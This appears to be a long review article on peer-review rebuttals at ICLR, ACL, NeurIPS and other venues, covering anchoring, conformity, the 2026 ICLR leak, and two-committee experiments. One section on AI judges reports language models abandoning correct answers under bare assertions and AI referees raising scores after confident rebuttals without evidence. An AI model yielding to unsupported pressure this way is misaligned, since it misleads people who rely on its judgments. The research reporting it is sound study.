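An experiment at ICLR 2025 shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built an AI tool that read each review alongside the paper and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and authors never saw them.

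Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. The tool posted suggestions on 18,946 of the selected reviews and found nothing to improve in most of the others. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6 percent revised their reviews before the authors saw them, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time.

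The feedback also led to a little more discussion. Authors wrote rebuttals that were 6 percent longer when the reviewer was in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote replies that were 5.5 percent longer. During the rebuttal period, 31.7 percent of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 30.6 percent of those without. But the average score change did not differ significantly between the two randomized groups, either before or during the rebuttal. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for papers with none, and this difference was not significant either.

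Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their reviews raised their overall scores significantly more during the rebuttal than those who ignored the feedback. They also raised their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution more. But reviewers chose whether to revise, and the comparison between randomly assigned groups shows no sign that feedback made reviewers more generous. A likelier explanation is that conscientious reviewers both revise their reviews and respond to rebuttals. Reviewers who submitted early were also more likely to revise, which is consistent with this explanation.

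The trial can't rule out a modest effect on later scores. Being in the feedback group led only about 13 in 100 reviewers to revise when they otherwise wouldn't have, so the group averages would show only about an eighth of any effect of revising. Thakkar and colleagues randomized help with writing the review, not participation in the discussion. To measure the effect of participation, a conference could send reminders to a random half of its silent reviewers and compare the final scores of everyone in both halves, including those who ignored the reminder.

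### What authors said when scores rose

Kargaran and colleagues also looked at how authors argued. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the author's answer to each of the reviewer's points for 4,000 papers from the two years. The labels recorded whether the author answered, whether the author agreed or disagreed, and what kind of answer it was. An "evidence-backed clarification" might contain formulas, new results, citations or a reference to a figure in the paper. A "generic or vague defense" might repeat an earlier claim or promise unspecified improvements.

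They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, the type of model that Gao and colleagues used for ACL, to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. Because they put all features on a common scale, the sizes of the weights are roughly comparable. The last column gives the standard deviation over ten runs of the model.

| Feature | Weight for a higher score | Variation between runs |
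|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own first score | −1.01 | 0.03 |
| Average of the other reviewers' first scores | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Evidence-backed clarification | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer engagement (number of notes) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Vague promise of future changes | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Technical details of the method | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| Generic or vague defense | −0.29 | 0.15 |

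The first scores dominate, as they did at ACL. Kargaran and colleagues highlight that evidence-backed answers go with higher scores and vague ones don't. This is weak evidence that reviewers respond to substance, because evidence-backed clarification has only slightly more weight than agreeing or disagreeing without giving a reason, and both weights vary a lot between runs. Giving technical details, which is one way of offering evidence, has a negative weight.

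The categories also overlap. Bare agreement counts as a kind of vague defense, and technical detail as a kind of evidence-backed clarification, so one answer can contribute to two weights with opposite signs. The reviewer's objection probably also affects the answer. Authors can just agree when a reviewer asks for a clearer caption, but they need technical detail when a reviewer doubts the main theorem. Reviewers with small complaints may be more likely to raise their scores whatever the author writes.

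The labels have two further weaknesses. First, GPT-4o was instructed to classify the form of each answer but wasn't asked to check whether the evidence was true or met the objection. An author who confidently cited an irrelevant experiment would get the same label as one who resolved the objection. Second, GPT-4o read the whole conversation, including the reviewer's replies. A reviewer's thanks for a convincing answer may have made the "evidence-backed" label more likely, in which case the label would partly record the outcome it was meant to predict. Kargaran and colleagues checked the labels by hand on only ten papers, with 81 percent agreement. They describe all their results as correlations and don't claim to have found what causes reviewers to change their scores.

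### When a review reads better than its score

A later study of the same two years found that the original review contains a strong predictor of score increases. In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini Flash 3.0, guess each score from the review text with the scores removed. Scores later rose in 31.9 percent of cases where the text sounded more positive than the reviewer's actual score, compared with 8.3 percent where it sounded more negative.

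A reviewer whose comments fit a 6 but who gives a 5 may not need much persuading to raise the score. The 5 might have been a slip, an unusually strict reading of the scale or a deliberately low starting point, and the rebuttal gives the reviewer a chance to match the score to the comments. The score would then rise without any change in the reviewer's opinion of the paper. If that opinion was sound, the new score may well be more accurate, but the author's argument deserves little credit for the change.

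Many reviewers seem to raise their overall score without reassessing much of the paper. ICLR reviewers rate soundness, contribution and presentation separately from the overall score, and also rate their own confidence. According to Kargaran and colleagues, 72 percent of the reviewers who raised the overall score in 2025 left the other ratings unchanged, and only 12 percent changed the soundness rating. If rebuttals mainly worked by showing reviewers that they had misjudged the method or the proof, we'd expect soundness ratings to change more often. But busy reviewers may update only the overall score because it's the one everybody looks at.

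Louis and colleagues then tested how much the exchange with the author adds to the original reviews in predicting which scores move. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen review whose score moved as more likely to move than a randomly chosen review whose score didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

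For 6,705 reviews with an active exchange, a model using only information from the initial reviews had an AUC of 0.747, which rose to 0.804 when features of the exchange were added. The model put about 25 percent of pairs in the wrong order without the exchange and about 20 percent with it. This clear improvement appears larger than the small gain from the author's response at ACL, though the two studies used different measures. Some of it may come from reviewers announcing their verdicts, since an exchange can include the reviewer's last reply.

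Louis and colleagues had one language model list 44 features and another label the exchanges for them without seeing whether the score had changed. This avoids some of the circularity in the GPT-4o labels. After a strict correction for testing many features at once, 23 held up with a different model and in a year held back for testing. Most of these described ways for a rebuttal to fail, which is consistent with the large negative weight on vague defenses in the earlier study.

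This suggests that reviewers notice when an author hasn't answered them, which is mildly encouraging about reviewers as judges. It's weaker evidence that they can tell a correct answer from a plausible one, because an author who replies to every point fluently but wrongly would avoid most of the obvious failures.

### The 2026 leak and the reset scores

On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned that a bug had leaked names, which led it to freeze the 2026 discussion and reset the scores. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but someone had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 papers. The next morning, a commenter was publicly naming reviewers on 600 papers.

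Authors can normally influence reviewers only through their arguments, because they don't know who the reviewers are. Once the bug exposed reviewers' names, people could also pressure them directly. ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. In its later retrospective, ICLR described reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. People might also have been exploiting the bug since November 11, when the discussion began, so the organizers couldn't assume that earlier score changes were unaffected.

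The reset removed any score changes caused by bribes or threats, along with every change that reviewers had made for good reasons. The organizers had no practical way to separate the two, since the data look the same whether a reviewer raised a score because of a sound argument or a threat.

ICLR also gave each paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. The new chairs read the original reviews and the frozen discussion, and had to infer "the expected outcome had discussion proceeded as normal". ICLR gave them extra time and grouped them in threes to consult on difficult cases. They accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408.

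ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and concluded that the approach had been effective. It probably did keep the conference running much as usual. But area chairs who try to predict the usual outcome will tend to reproduce the usual pattern, including its errors, so the similarity doesn't show whether they chose the right papers. The reset also wasn't a clean test of reviewing without rebuttals, because chairs could read the authors' replies and any comment in which a reviewer had announced a higher score before the freeze.

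Restoring the first scores also restored the quirks of individual reviewers. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used the 2026 reviews to estimate how reviewers as a group turn ratings for soundness, contribution and presentation into an overall score. They then looked for reviewers whose overall scores differed from what the group pattern would predict from their ratings. Under a simplified model of how ICLR makes decisions, removing these differences would change nearly 16 percent of decisions. This suggests that many papers were close enough to the acceptance threshold for one reviewer's habits to affect the outcome, which also gives people a reason to bribe a single reviewer.

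Because of the reset, the 2026 scores on OpenReview are the restored scores from before the discussion, as Arbuzov and colleagues point out, whereas the scores for earlier years are those that stood after the rebuttal. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ratings of 18,789 submissions from 2026 but describes them as the scores standing after the author response and discussion. Its main finding, that ratings rise somewhat more steeply with an author's reputation when the paper was already public as a preprint, may still hold. But it would then describe reviewers' first impressions, and it can't show whether the rebuttal weakens or strengthens the advantage.

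With older data, a researcher can easily make the opposite mistake and pair the text of the original review with a score from after the rebuttal. *From peer review nuances to best practices* tested how well language models predict a score from a review's text. The models appeared to perform better with the mismatched scores than with the correct ones, and a different model ranked first. Anyone who compares the public scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026 will be mixing scores from after the rebuttal with scores from before it, and could easily mistake the reset for reviewers becoming harsher.

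## A randomized test of anchoring in reviewers

Most reviewers don't change their scores after a rebuttal. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* reports that about three quarters kept theirs in its 2025 data. Liu and colleagues quote a chair of NAACL 2013, a natural language processing conference, who called the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". One possible reason is that reviewers stay too close to their first score even after the author has shown that it was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial.

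### Anchoring and unchanged scores

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often make an estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and they usually adjust too little. In one demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

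An anchor can also come from a person's own thinking, as a reviewer's first score could. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. In that time people can multiply only the first few numbers, then must guess upwards from there. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a 2006 article, likewise found that people tend to adjust too little from anchors they generate themselves.

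Conference records can't test for anchoring. Let I be a reviewer's first score, R the score after the rebuttal, and C the score the same reviewer would have given if the paper had included the rebuttal's information from the start. When I is below C, anchoring means that R stays below C too, but the records contain only I and R. A reviewer who gives a 5 and keeps it may be anchored, but if the rebuttal was weak, C may also be 5. The reviewer may also have ignored the rebuttal, or may hold the original mistake against the author. Even a reviewer who goes from 5 to 6 may be anchored, because they might have given an 8 with all the facts at the start.

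Looking at which first scores change doesn't help much to test for anchoring. Arbuzov and colleagues mention that a low first score may just have more room to rise on a bounded scale, in which case it is no evidence that the reviewer had already decided.

### The frozen figure

Liu and colleagues estimated C with a control group. They randomly divided 108 researchers into two groups of 54 and had everyone review their fake paper. The paper described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites and presented its main result in an animated figure. The control group saw the working animation, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale, a gain of about 0.4. The experimental group saw only a frozen first frame, which showed a gain of 0.02. After submitting their reviews, the experimental group saw the working animation and could revise anything they had written.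 Without anchoring, their revised scores should be similar to the control group's.

It was hard to add this information without changing anything else. If an author admits a mistake, a reviewer may keep the score low to penalise carelessness, which would look just like anchoring. Liu and colleagues therefore blamed a technical error. Each participant joined a half-hour video call, supposedly for a study of new media in papers, and filled in a review form that asked for comments on animated figures. Participants who saw the frozen figure normally answered "N/A" to that question. The experimenter then acted confused, secretly switched the web page to the working version and suggested reloading it. This correction was relevant whatever the reviewer had criticised, whereas real rebuttals have to address each review's specific criticisms. No participant worked out the study's true purpose.

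All participants had published in computer science within the previous five years. All but seven were PhD students, compared with about a third of the reviewers at NeurIPS 2016. Participants gave the paper an Overall score from 1 to 10 and scored five aspects of it from 1 to 4. The new figure should matter most for the Evaluation score, which rates how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

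### Revised scores and the control group

Liu and colleagues compared the groups using the Vargha-Delaney A. This is the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen experimental score, with a tie counting as half:

A = (pairs where the control score is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

If two control reviewers give 6 and 7, and two experimental reviewers give 5 and 6, the control score is higher in three of the four pairs and equal in one, so A is 3.5/4, or 0.875. An A of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher. Because A uses only the order of the scores, it doesn't assume that the step from 4 to 5 means as much as the step from 7 to 8.

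| Experimental group's score | Its mean | Control mean | A (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, first | 1.91 | 2.35 | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.73) | 0.0096 |
| Evaluation, revised | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59) | 0.61 |
| Overall, first | 5.52 | 6.04 | 0.59 (0.48 to 0.69) | 0.058 |
| Overall, revised | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.61) | 0.61 |

The frozen figure clearly lowered reviewers' first scores for Evaluation and probably lowered those for Overall. The revised scores show no significant sign of anchoring. The gap in mean scores closed completely for Evaluation and by about three quarters for Overall.

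Even so, 39 of the 54 reviewers kept their Overall score, nine raised it by one point and six by two. More than half changed none of their scores, although the paper's main result had become about twenty times larger. The control group, which saw the right figure from the start, scored the paper only about half a point higher out of ten, which suggests that most reviewers had little reason to change their scores. The share who kept their Overall score, 72 percent, is close to the share at ICLR. A conference could therefore see most scores stay the same after good rebuttals without any anchoring, because one corrected point often matters little to the overall judgment.

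### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Liu and colleagues aimed for at least 100 participants, which they estimated would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points in the Overall score. They based this on ICLR 2022, where the variance of scores for the same paper averaged 1.53. In the trial, the variance was 2.00 for the control scores and 2.53 for the revised ones. With those variances, a standard calculation shows that the difference would have to be about 0.7 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Even with the assumed variance of 1.53, it would have to be about 0.6, so the original estimate looks too optimistic.

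The trial was therefore too small to show much about the Overall score. Even if anchoring had been complete and no reviewer had revised that score, the anchoring test would have narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold. It would have repeated the comparison of first scores in the table's third row, where p = 0.058.

The Evaluation score is more informative, because we would have seen p = 0.0096 if reviewers had not revised it at all. For the revised scores, the 95 percent interval for A ends at 0.59, below the first scores' 0.64. But it includes 0.57, which is about what we'd see if reviewers had closed only half of the gap. The best estimate is that reviewers fully accounted for the correction, but a fair amount of anchoring is still possible.

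The preregistered plan specified only a difference in mean Overall scores. Liu and colleagues say they added the Evaluation comparison because their figure targeted the Evaluation score, and switched from means to A because the scale's steps may not be equal. The change doesn't seem to have hidden anything, as the difference in Overall means was only 0.13, well within what chance could produce.

Reviewers with low confidence may be more prone to anchoring. Their revised Overall scores averaged 5.62 in the experimental group and 6.15 in the control group, while confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both. But each group had only 13 low-confidence reviewers, so this result is only a reason to study the question further.

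### Easy corrections and real rebuttals

The correction in this trial was about as easy to accept as a correction can be. Reviewers could read the new result off the figure without having to trust the author. They could also accept it without losing face, since they had judged the frozen figure correctly and the web page was at fault. Under these conditions, reviewers seem able to take a correction fully into account, at least in the score it directly affects.

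In most real rebuttals, an author with an interest in the outcome argues that the reviewer was mistaken, and the claim may still be in dispute afterwards. Other reviewers and the area chair can see when a reviewer changes position, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may defend their first position to protect their image. A real paper's acceptance is also at stake. The trial had none of these conditions, so its null result doesn't rule out anchoring among conference reviewers.

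Other features may have affected the result in either direction. Participants revised within minutes, at the request of an experimenter still on the call, and this may have nudged them to change something. But some said they couldn't tell whether even the larger gain mattered, which would have weakened the correction. Liu and colleagues also note that they used only one paper.

More important for oversight, every correction in the trial was true, so the trial provides some evidence about the correction rate c but none about the misleading rate m. A reviewer who believed anything on the screen would have done perfectly. Measuring m would require a third group that sees the right figure first and then receives a false "correction".

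### Related tests on AI judges

There seems to be no published replication with human reviewers. Several teams have run related experiments on language models, where researchers can erase a judge's memory of its first answer, as they cannot with people.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. Gemma then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. It appeared to anchor strongly on its first answer, changing it 13.1 percent of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent.

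But Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. By Bayes' rule, a judge who is 80 percent sure and then hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time should still be about 63 percent sure:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should under this rule. The two errors partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average about 0.09 too high when it could see that answer and 0.30 too low when it couldn't. Hiding the first answer to reduce anchoring would therefore have made Gemma's confidence less accurate here.

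*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) has the design closest to the frozen-figure one. Kim and Khashabi took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's reasoning, either as a user's reply to its own answer or side by side with that answer for a fresh judgment. Anchoring would make the model less likely to switch when the reasoning came as a reply, but seven of the eight models were more likely to switch.

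Kim and Khashabi report results separately for answers that were initially right and initially wrong, which gives c and m directly. Averaged over the models, c was 66 percent and m was 45 percent when the argument came as a reply, compared with 56 and 31 percent side by side. At these rates, a reply raises accuracy only if fewer than about 60 percent of the challenged answers were initially right. For a side-by-side comparison, the threshold is about 64 percent.

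A bare assertion such as "The answer should be C" produced a c of 93 percent and an m of 76 percent. This judge would look close to ideal in a test that used only true corrections, like the trial with the frozen figure. Two other papers also found that models yield too easily. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), AI referees raised their scores for 81 percent of papers after a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (2026) reports that models tend to drop answers when some of the support is withdrawn, even if the answers are still justified.

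Language models' judgements do seem to shift towards earlier verdicts from someone else. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models give 20 texts scores out of 5, with or without a note giving a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave scores 0.03 to 0.71 points lower with the note. The note also said that the text was a revision, so the number may not be the only cause. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave about the same score whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9. In ordinary anchoring, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than 3.9 does, so the model may just have inferred that the text had failed before. On a summary task, its scores did rise with the earlier one.

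Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 business messages that another system had labelled wrongly. It labelled 21.6 percent of them correctly when it couldn't see the old label, but only 11.3 percent when it could. In a second set, they supplied wrong labels for messages that GPT-4.1 could otherwise get right, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of 167 cases. Telling it to disregard the earlier label reduced this to 7 of 163, but the same instruction didn't help with numerical scores on the one task where they tried it.

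An anchor can also help if it's right. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) asked models to score 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. Including the human experts' score in the prompt raised the largest model's agreement with the experts from 64 to 84 percent. The models didn't simply copy the score they were given. When shown each possible score in turn, they matched it 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had ignored it. In the smaller model that Preiss and Yang studied most closely, including the experts' score fixed only 69 of 150 disagreements with the experts.

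## Whether agreement after discussion makes selection better

A judge who learns an expert's score can become more accurate by moving towards it, and a reviewer who reads two colleagues' scores is in a similar position. So it isn't necessarily a bias when reviewers' scores converge after a rebuttal, as they did at ACL and ICLR. Whether this convergence helps a conference choose better papers depends on what the reviewers learned from each other and how the area chair uses the scores.

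### Pooling and conformity

Suppose each reviewer's score is a noisy measure of the paper's quality, x = q + e, where q is the quality and e is an error that varies by reviewer. The most accurate estimate a reviewer can make is an average of all the scores they know, with each weighted in inverse proportion to the variance of its error. If three reviewers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each score gets a weight of one third, and the average has a third of the error variance of a single score. A reviewer who gave a 3 and then sees two 6s should therefore move to 5. This is pooling, which treats other reviewers' scores as evidence of quality. A reviewer who conforms may make the same move, but only because the others hold a different view.

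The two reviewers who gave a 6 should pool as well, which brings them down to 5. The mean is then 5, as it was before anyone moved. An area chair who averages the initial scores has already done this pooling. If the reviewers exchange only scores, each reviewer becomes more accurate but the panel as a whole doesn't. Discussion can improve the panel's judgment only if it brings out information the scores didn't contain, such as why one reviewer gave a 3.

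Now suppose that only the low reviewer moves, and goes all the way to 6. The mean rises from 5 to 6, which can easily turn a rejection into an acceptance, although nobody has learned anything new about the paper. The area chair also sees three reviewers who agree, and may take them for three independent recommendations. (A panel of judges in an AI debate would have the same problem if they saw each other's verdicts before voting.)

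If the 3 came from a misreading that the author has cleared up, moving it to 6 is a correction. But the low reviewer may have found a real flaw that the others missed, in which case the 3 was the most reliable of the three scores. If its error has a quarter of the variance of the other two scores' errors, the weights become 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the best estimate is 4. Discussion then moves the mean from 5 to 6, further above that estimate.

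### Who speaks first

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested one way discussion might distort decisions. Earlier laboratory studies suggested that groups tend to follow whoever speaks first, which the researchers call herding. At ICML 2020, they took 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed and randomly split them into two groups. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They contacted both reviewers because many reviewers never post anything, and asking only one would have changed who took part as well as who went first.

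The requests had a large effect on who opened the discussion. The most positive reviewer opened it for 53 percent of papers in the first group and 9 percent in the second, while the most negative reviewer opened it for 15 and 59 percent. ICML accepted 21 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second, although herding should have led to more acceptances in the first. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and its 95 percent interval extends to only about one percentage point in favor of the first group. Since the requests changed the opener for fewer than half of the papers, the effect of an actual change could be somewhat larger, perhaps two points.

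The scores still converged. In both groups, the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth, while the mean rose by only 0.01 points on a six-point scale. The openers in the first group lowered their scores by an average of 0.10 points, those in the second raised theirs by 0.20, and the other reviewers' changes offset these moves. We'd expect this pattern if equally reliable reviewers pooled their scores, but also if everyone drifted to the middle to avoid an argument. Either way, an area chair who averaged the scores would get almost the same number as before.

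The trial could detect only an effect of speaking order. Reviewers in both groups could read all the reviews before anyone posted, so any influence from the scores themselves would have been the same in both. The trial also had no group without a discussion and no outside measure of paper quality. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but not with reviewers from other pairs.

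### Invented scores

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence among Experts*, tested whether seeing other people's scores, without any arguments, can change an expert's score. In a real competition for biomedical research proposals, faculty members at seven US medical schools scored each proposal from 1 to 8. After submitting a score, the reviewer saw a made-up range, such as "2-5", presented as other reviewers' scores. The whole range was always either above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers saw no comments or names, and could then revise their score. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again.

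Reviewers revised their scores in 47.1 percent of the reviews with invented scores and in none of the control reviews. All but one of the revisions moved towards the invented scores, and 87 percent were by a single point. The competition used only the original scores to choose winners. The researchers calculated that only two of six winners would have kept their awards if it had used the revised scores.

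Because the researchers chose the numbers at random, this shows that other people's scores alone can cause someone to change their score. At ACL, the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' scores was a good predictor of score changes, but those reviewers had also read each other's comments.

The experiment doesn't show that the reviewers were conforming, however. The process was anonymous, which removed most of the social reasons to defer. The reviewers also believed that the scores came from other experts, and an accurate reviewer would have given those scores some weight. By that standard, almost all of them should have adjusted their own scores at least a little, but more than half made no change. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says it is generally good to take other serious experts' opinions into account.

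Some evidence suggests that reviewers didn't pool their judgments as well as they could have. Ideally, more reliable reviewers would give more weight to their own scores. Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers did so about 24 points less often than others. But men's first scores were no closer than women's to the average for the proposal, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer than other people's. If this average is a fair guide to quality, pooling gave extra influence to reviewers who were no more accurate. It's a rough guide, though, because a reviewer who is far from the average may be the only one who is right.

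Reviewers were least likely to change very low scores. They raised 24 percent of them, but lowered 64 percent of very high scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers may find it more embarrassing to have missed a flaw than to have been too strict. At ICLR, by contrast, low scores often rise and high ones rarely fall. The two settings differ in many ways, but this contrast makes it less likely that low scores rise at ICLR simply because reviewers follow their colleagues.

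The obvious alternative is the authors' replies, which the medical reviewers did not have. Arbuzov and colleagues cite Louis and colleagues, who found that ICLR reviewers raised 27.0 percent of scores when the author had replied to the review and 2.7 percent when the author had not. Part of that gap must come from authors who did not reply because they had given up on weak papers.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

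None of these experiments can show whether the scores became more accurate. The closest test is the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, which gave 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee couldn't influence those on the other, so conformity within a committee couldn't explain any convergence between the two committees' scores.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the correlation between the committees' mean scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 when the reviews came out to 0.586 at the end. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 0.55 for the 166 papers in the 2014 experiment, after adjusting for how harsh reviewers were.

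The correlation can be turned into a rough measure of accuracy. Suppose each committee's mean score is q + e, where q is what both committees see in the paper and e is an independent error. Then

correlation between committees = var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

and the correlation between one committee's mean and q is the square root of this. It rose from about 0.76 to 0.77. In other words, the error variance fell by about 4 percent relative to the variance of q. If rebuttal and discussion had removed a fifth of the error, the correlation between committees would have reached about 0.63. With 882 papers, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the small gain could be chance, but a gain that large would probably have shown up.

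Discussion may still have been useful. If reviewers only move toward their own committee's mean score, that mean and the correlation between committees stay the same. New information from authors would raise the correlation, while one-sided conformity would add noise and lower it. A result close to zero could mean that both effects were small or that they cancelled out.

Uneven replies may also have hidden a gain. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores, which would make the two committees disagree more even if each responded sensibly to what it read. But the effect on decisions was probably limited, because NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers.

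The test can also miss errors that both committees share. The same authors wrote both sets of replies, so a misleading argument could persuade both committees and raise the correlation. Both committees might have the same fashionable preferences, which would count as part of q. But two committees can also disagree for good reasons if they value different things in a paper.

Agreement within a committee can mean little. For 24 papers, one committee unanimously favored acceptance and the other unanimously favored rejection, so neither area chair would have had any sign that the decision was in doubt. Overall, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

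After the decisions, area chairs and senior area chairs could read the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48 percent of responses, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45 percent they thought their own committee was right, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was. Responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the people who replied may have been unusually diligent.

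In some cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS normally accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either recommended it, but it rejected four such papers because of what it considered a fatal flaw. One of the four had been recommended for a spotlight, a distinction for stronger papers. Averaging everyone's scores is wrong in cases like these, because one reviewer's observation of a serious flaw should outweigh several favourable impressions.

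### A smaller conference where discussion seemed to help

An experiment at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), described in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM), gave a more encouraging result. Its author, Hannah Bast, chaired the symposium's more practical track and had two 12-member committees each review all 51 submissions. Members first wrote their reviews without seeing anyone else's, then discussed the papers one by one, and finally compared the undecided papers and voted.

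Bast measured how similarly the two committees ranked the papers that at least came into consideration, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. It was 0.46 after the first reviews, 0.63 after the discussion of individual papers and 0.58 at the end. The increase to 0.63 was statistically significant (p = 0.02). She lists no author rebuttal phase, so this increase would have come from the reviewers themselves.

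The effect on decisions is much less certain. Figures in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2019) imply that if each committee had accepted its 11 best papers, they would have had 6 in common before discussion, 8 after it and 7 at the end, a change of only one or two papers. Bast had also taken unusual care to get replies from committee members, who in her experience often don't respond in discussions. ESA may therefore show what discussion can do when people take part, rather than what it does at a large conference such as NeurIPS.

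Evidence from grant review is closer to the NeurIPS result. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of an EU funding programme, cites two studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among raters without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line.

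Reviewers on a panel can agree more after discussion without judging better. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), which covers proposals to use a large telescope array, found that reviewers agreed more after their panels had discussed and rescored the proposals, and attributed this to convergence. Only a comparison with a separate panel could show whether the new scores were also more reliable.

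### Lone low reviews at ICLR

No one has run a two-committee experiment at ICLR, where scores change more often and mostly upwards. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at papers with a lone low review, like the one with scores of 3, 6 and 6. They define this as a review that scores at least two points below every other review, when the other scores are within two points of each other. In 2025, about 30 percent of the papers that authors didn't withdraw had such a review.

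The reviewer raised the low score in 49 percent of these cases. ICLR accepted 53 percent of the papers whose low score rose and 19 percent of the others. As with the raised scores at ACL, this doesn't show that the change caused the acceptance, because the records don't show which came first.

A single low review hurts a paper's chances of acceptance less than its effect on the mean score would suggest. In 2025, ICLR accepted 35 percent of papers with a single low review, and 29 percent of papers with the same first-round mean but no such review. Area chairs may discount these reviews, or the reviewers who wrote them may be easier to persuade than a uniformly lukewarm panel.

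Most lone low reviews could be ordinary disagreement, and they don't seem to come from an unusual group of harsh reviewers. Using a narrower definition and including withdrawn papers, Arbuzov and colleagues found a lone low review on 5.2 percent of papers in 2025. Their model, in which every reviewer makes the same kind of random error, predicts 5.1 percent. But we can't tell from these percentages which reviewers had misread the paper and which had noticed a flaw that everyone else missed.

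### Where the extra agreement came from

For ICLR 2025 papers that remained under review until a decision, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate this correlation as B/(B + W), where B is the variance between papers and W is the variance among reviews of the same paper. B rose from 0.37 to 0.90, while W fell from 2.12 to 1.81. If only W had changed, the correlation would have reached 0.17. Most of the increase therefore came from different papers' scores moving further apart, rather than from each paper's reviewers moving closer together.

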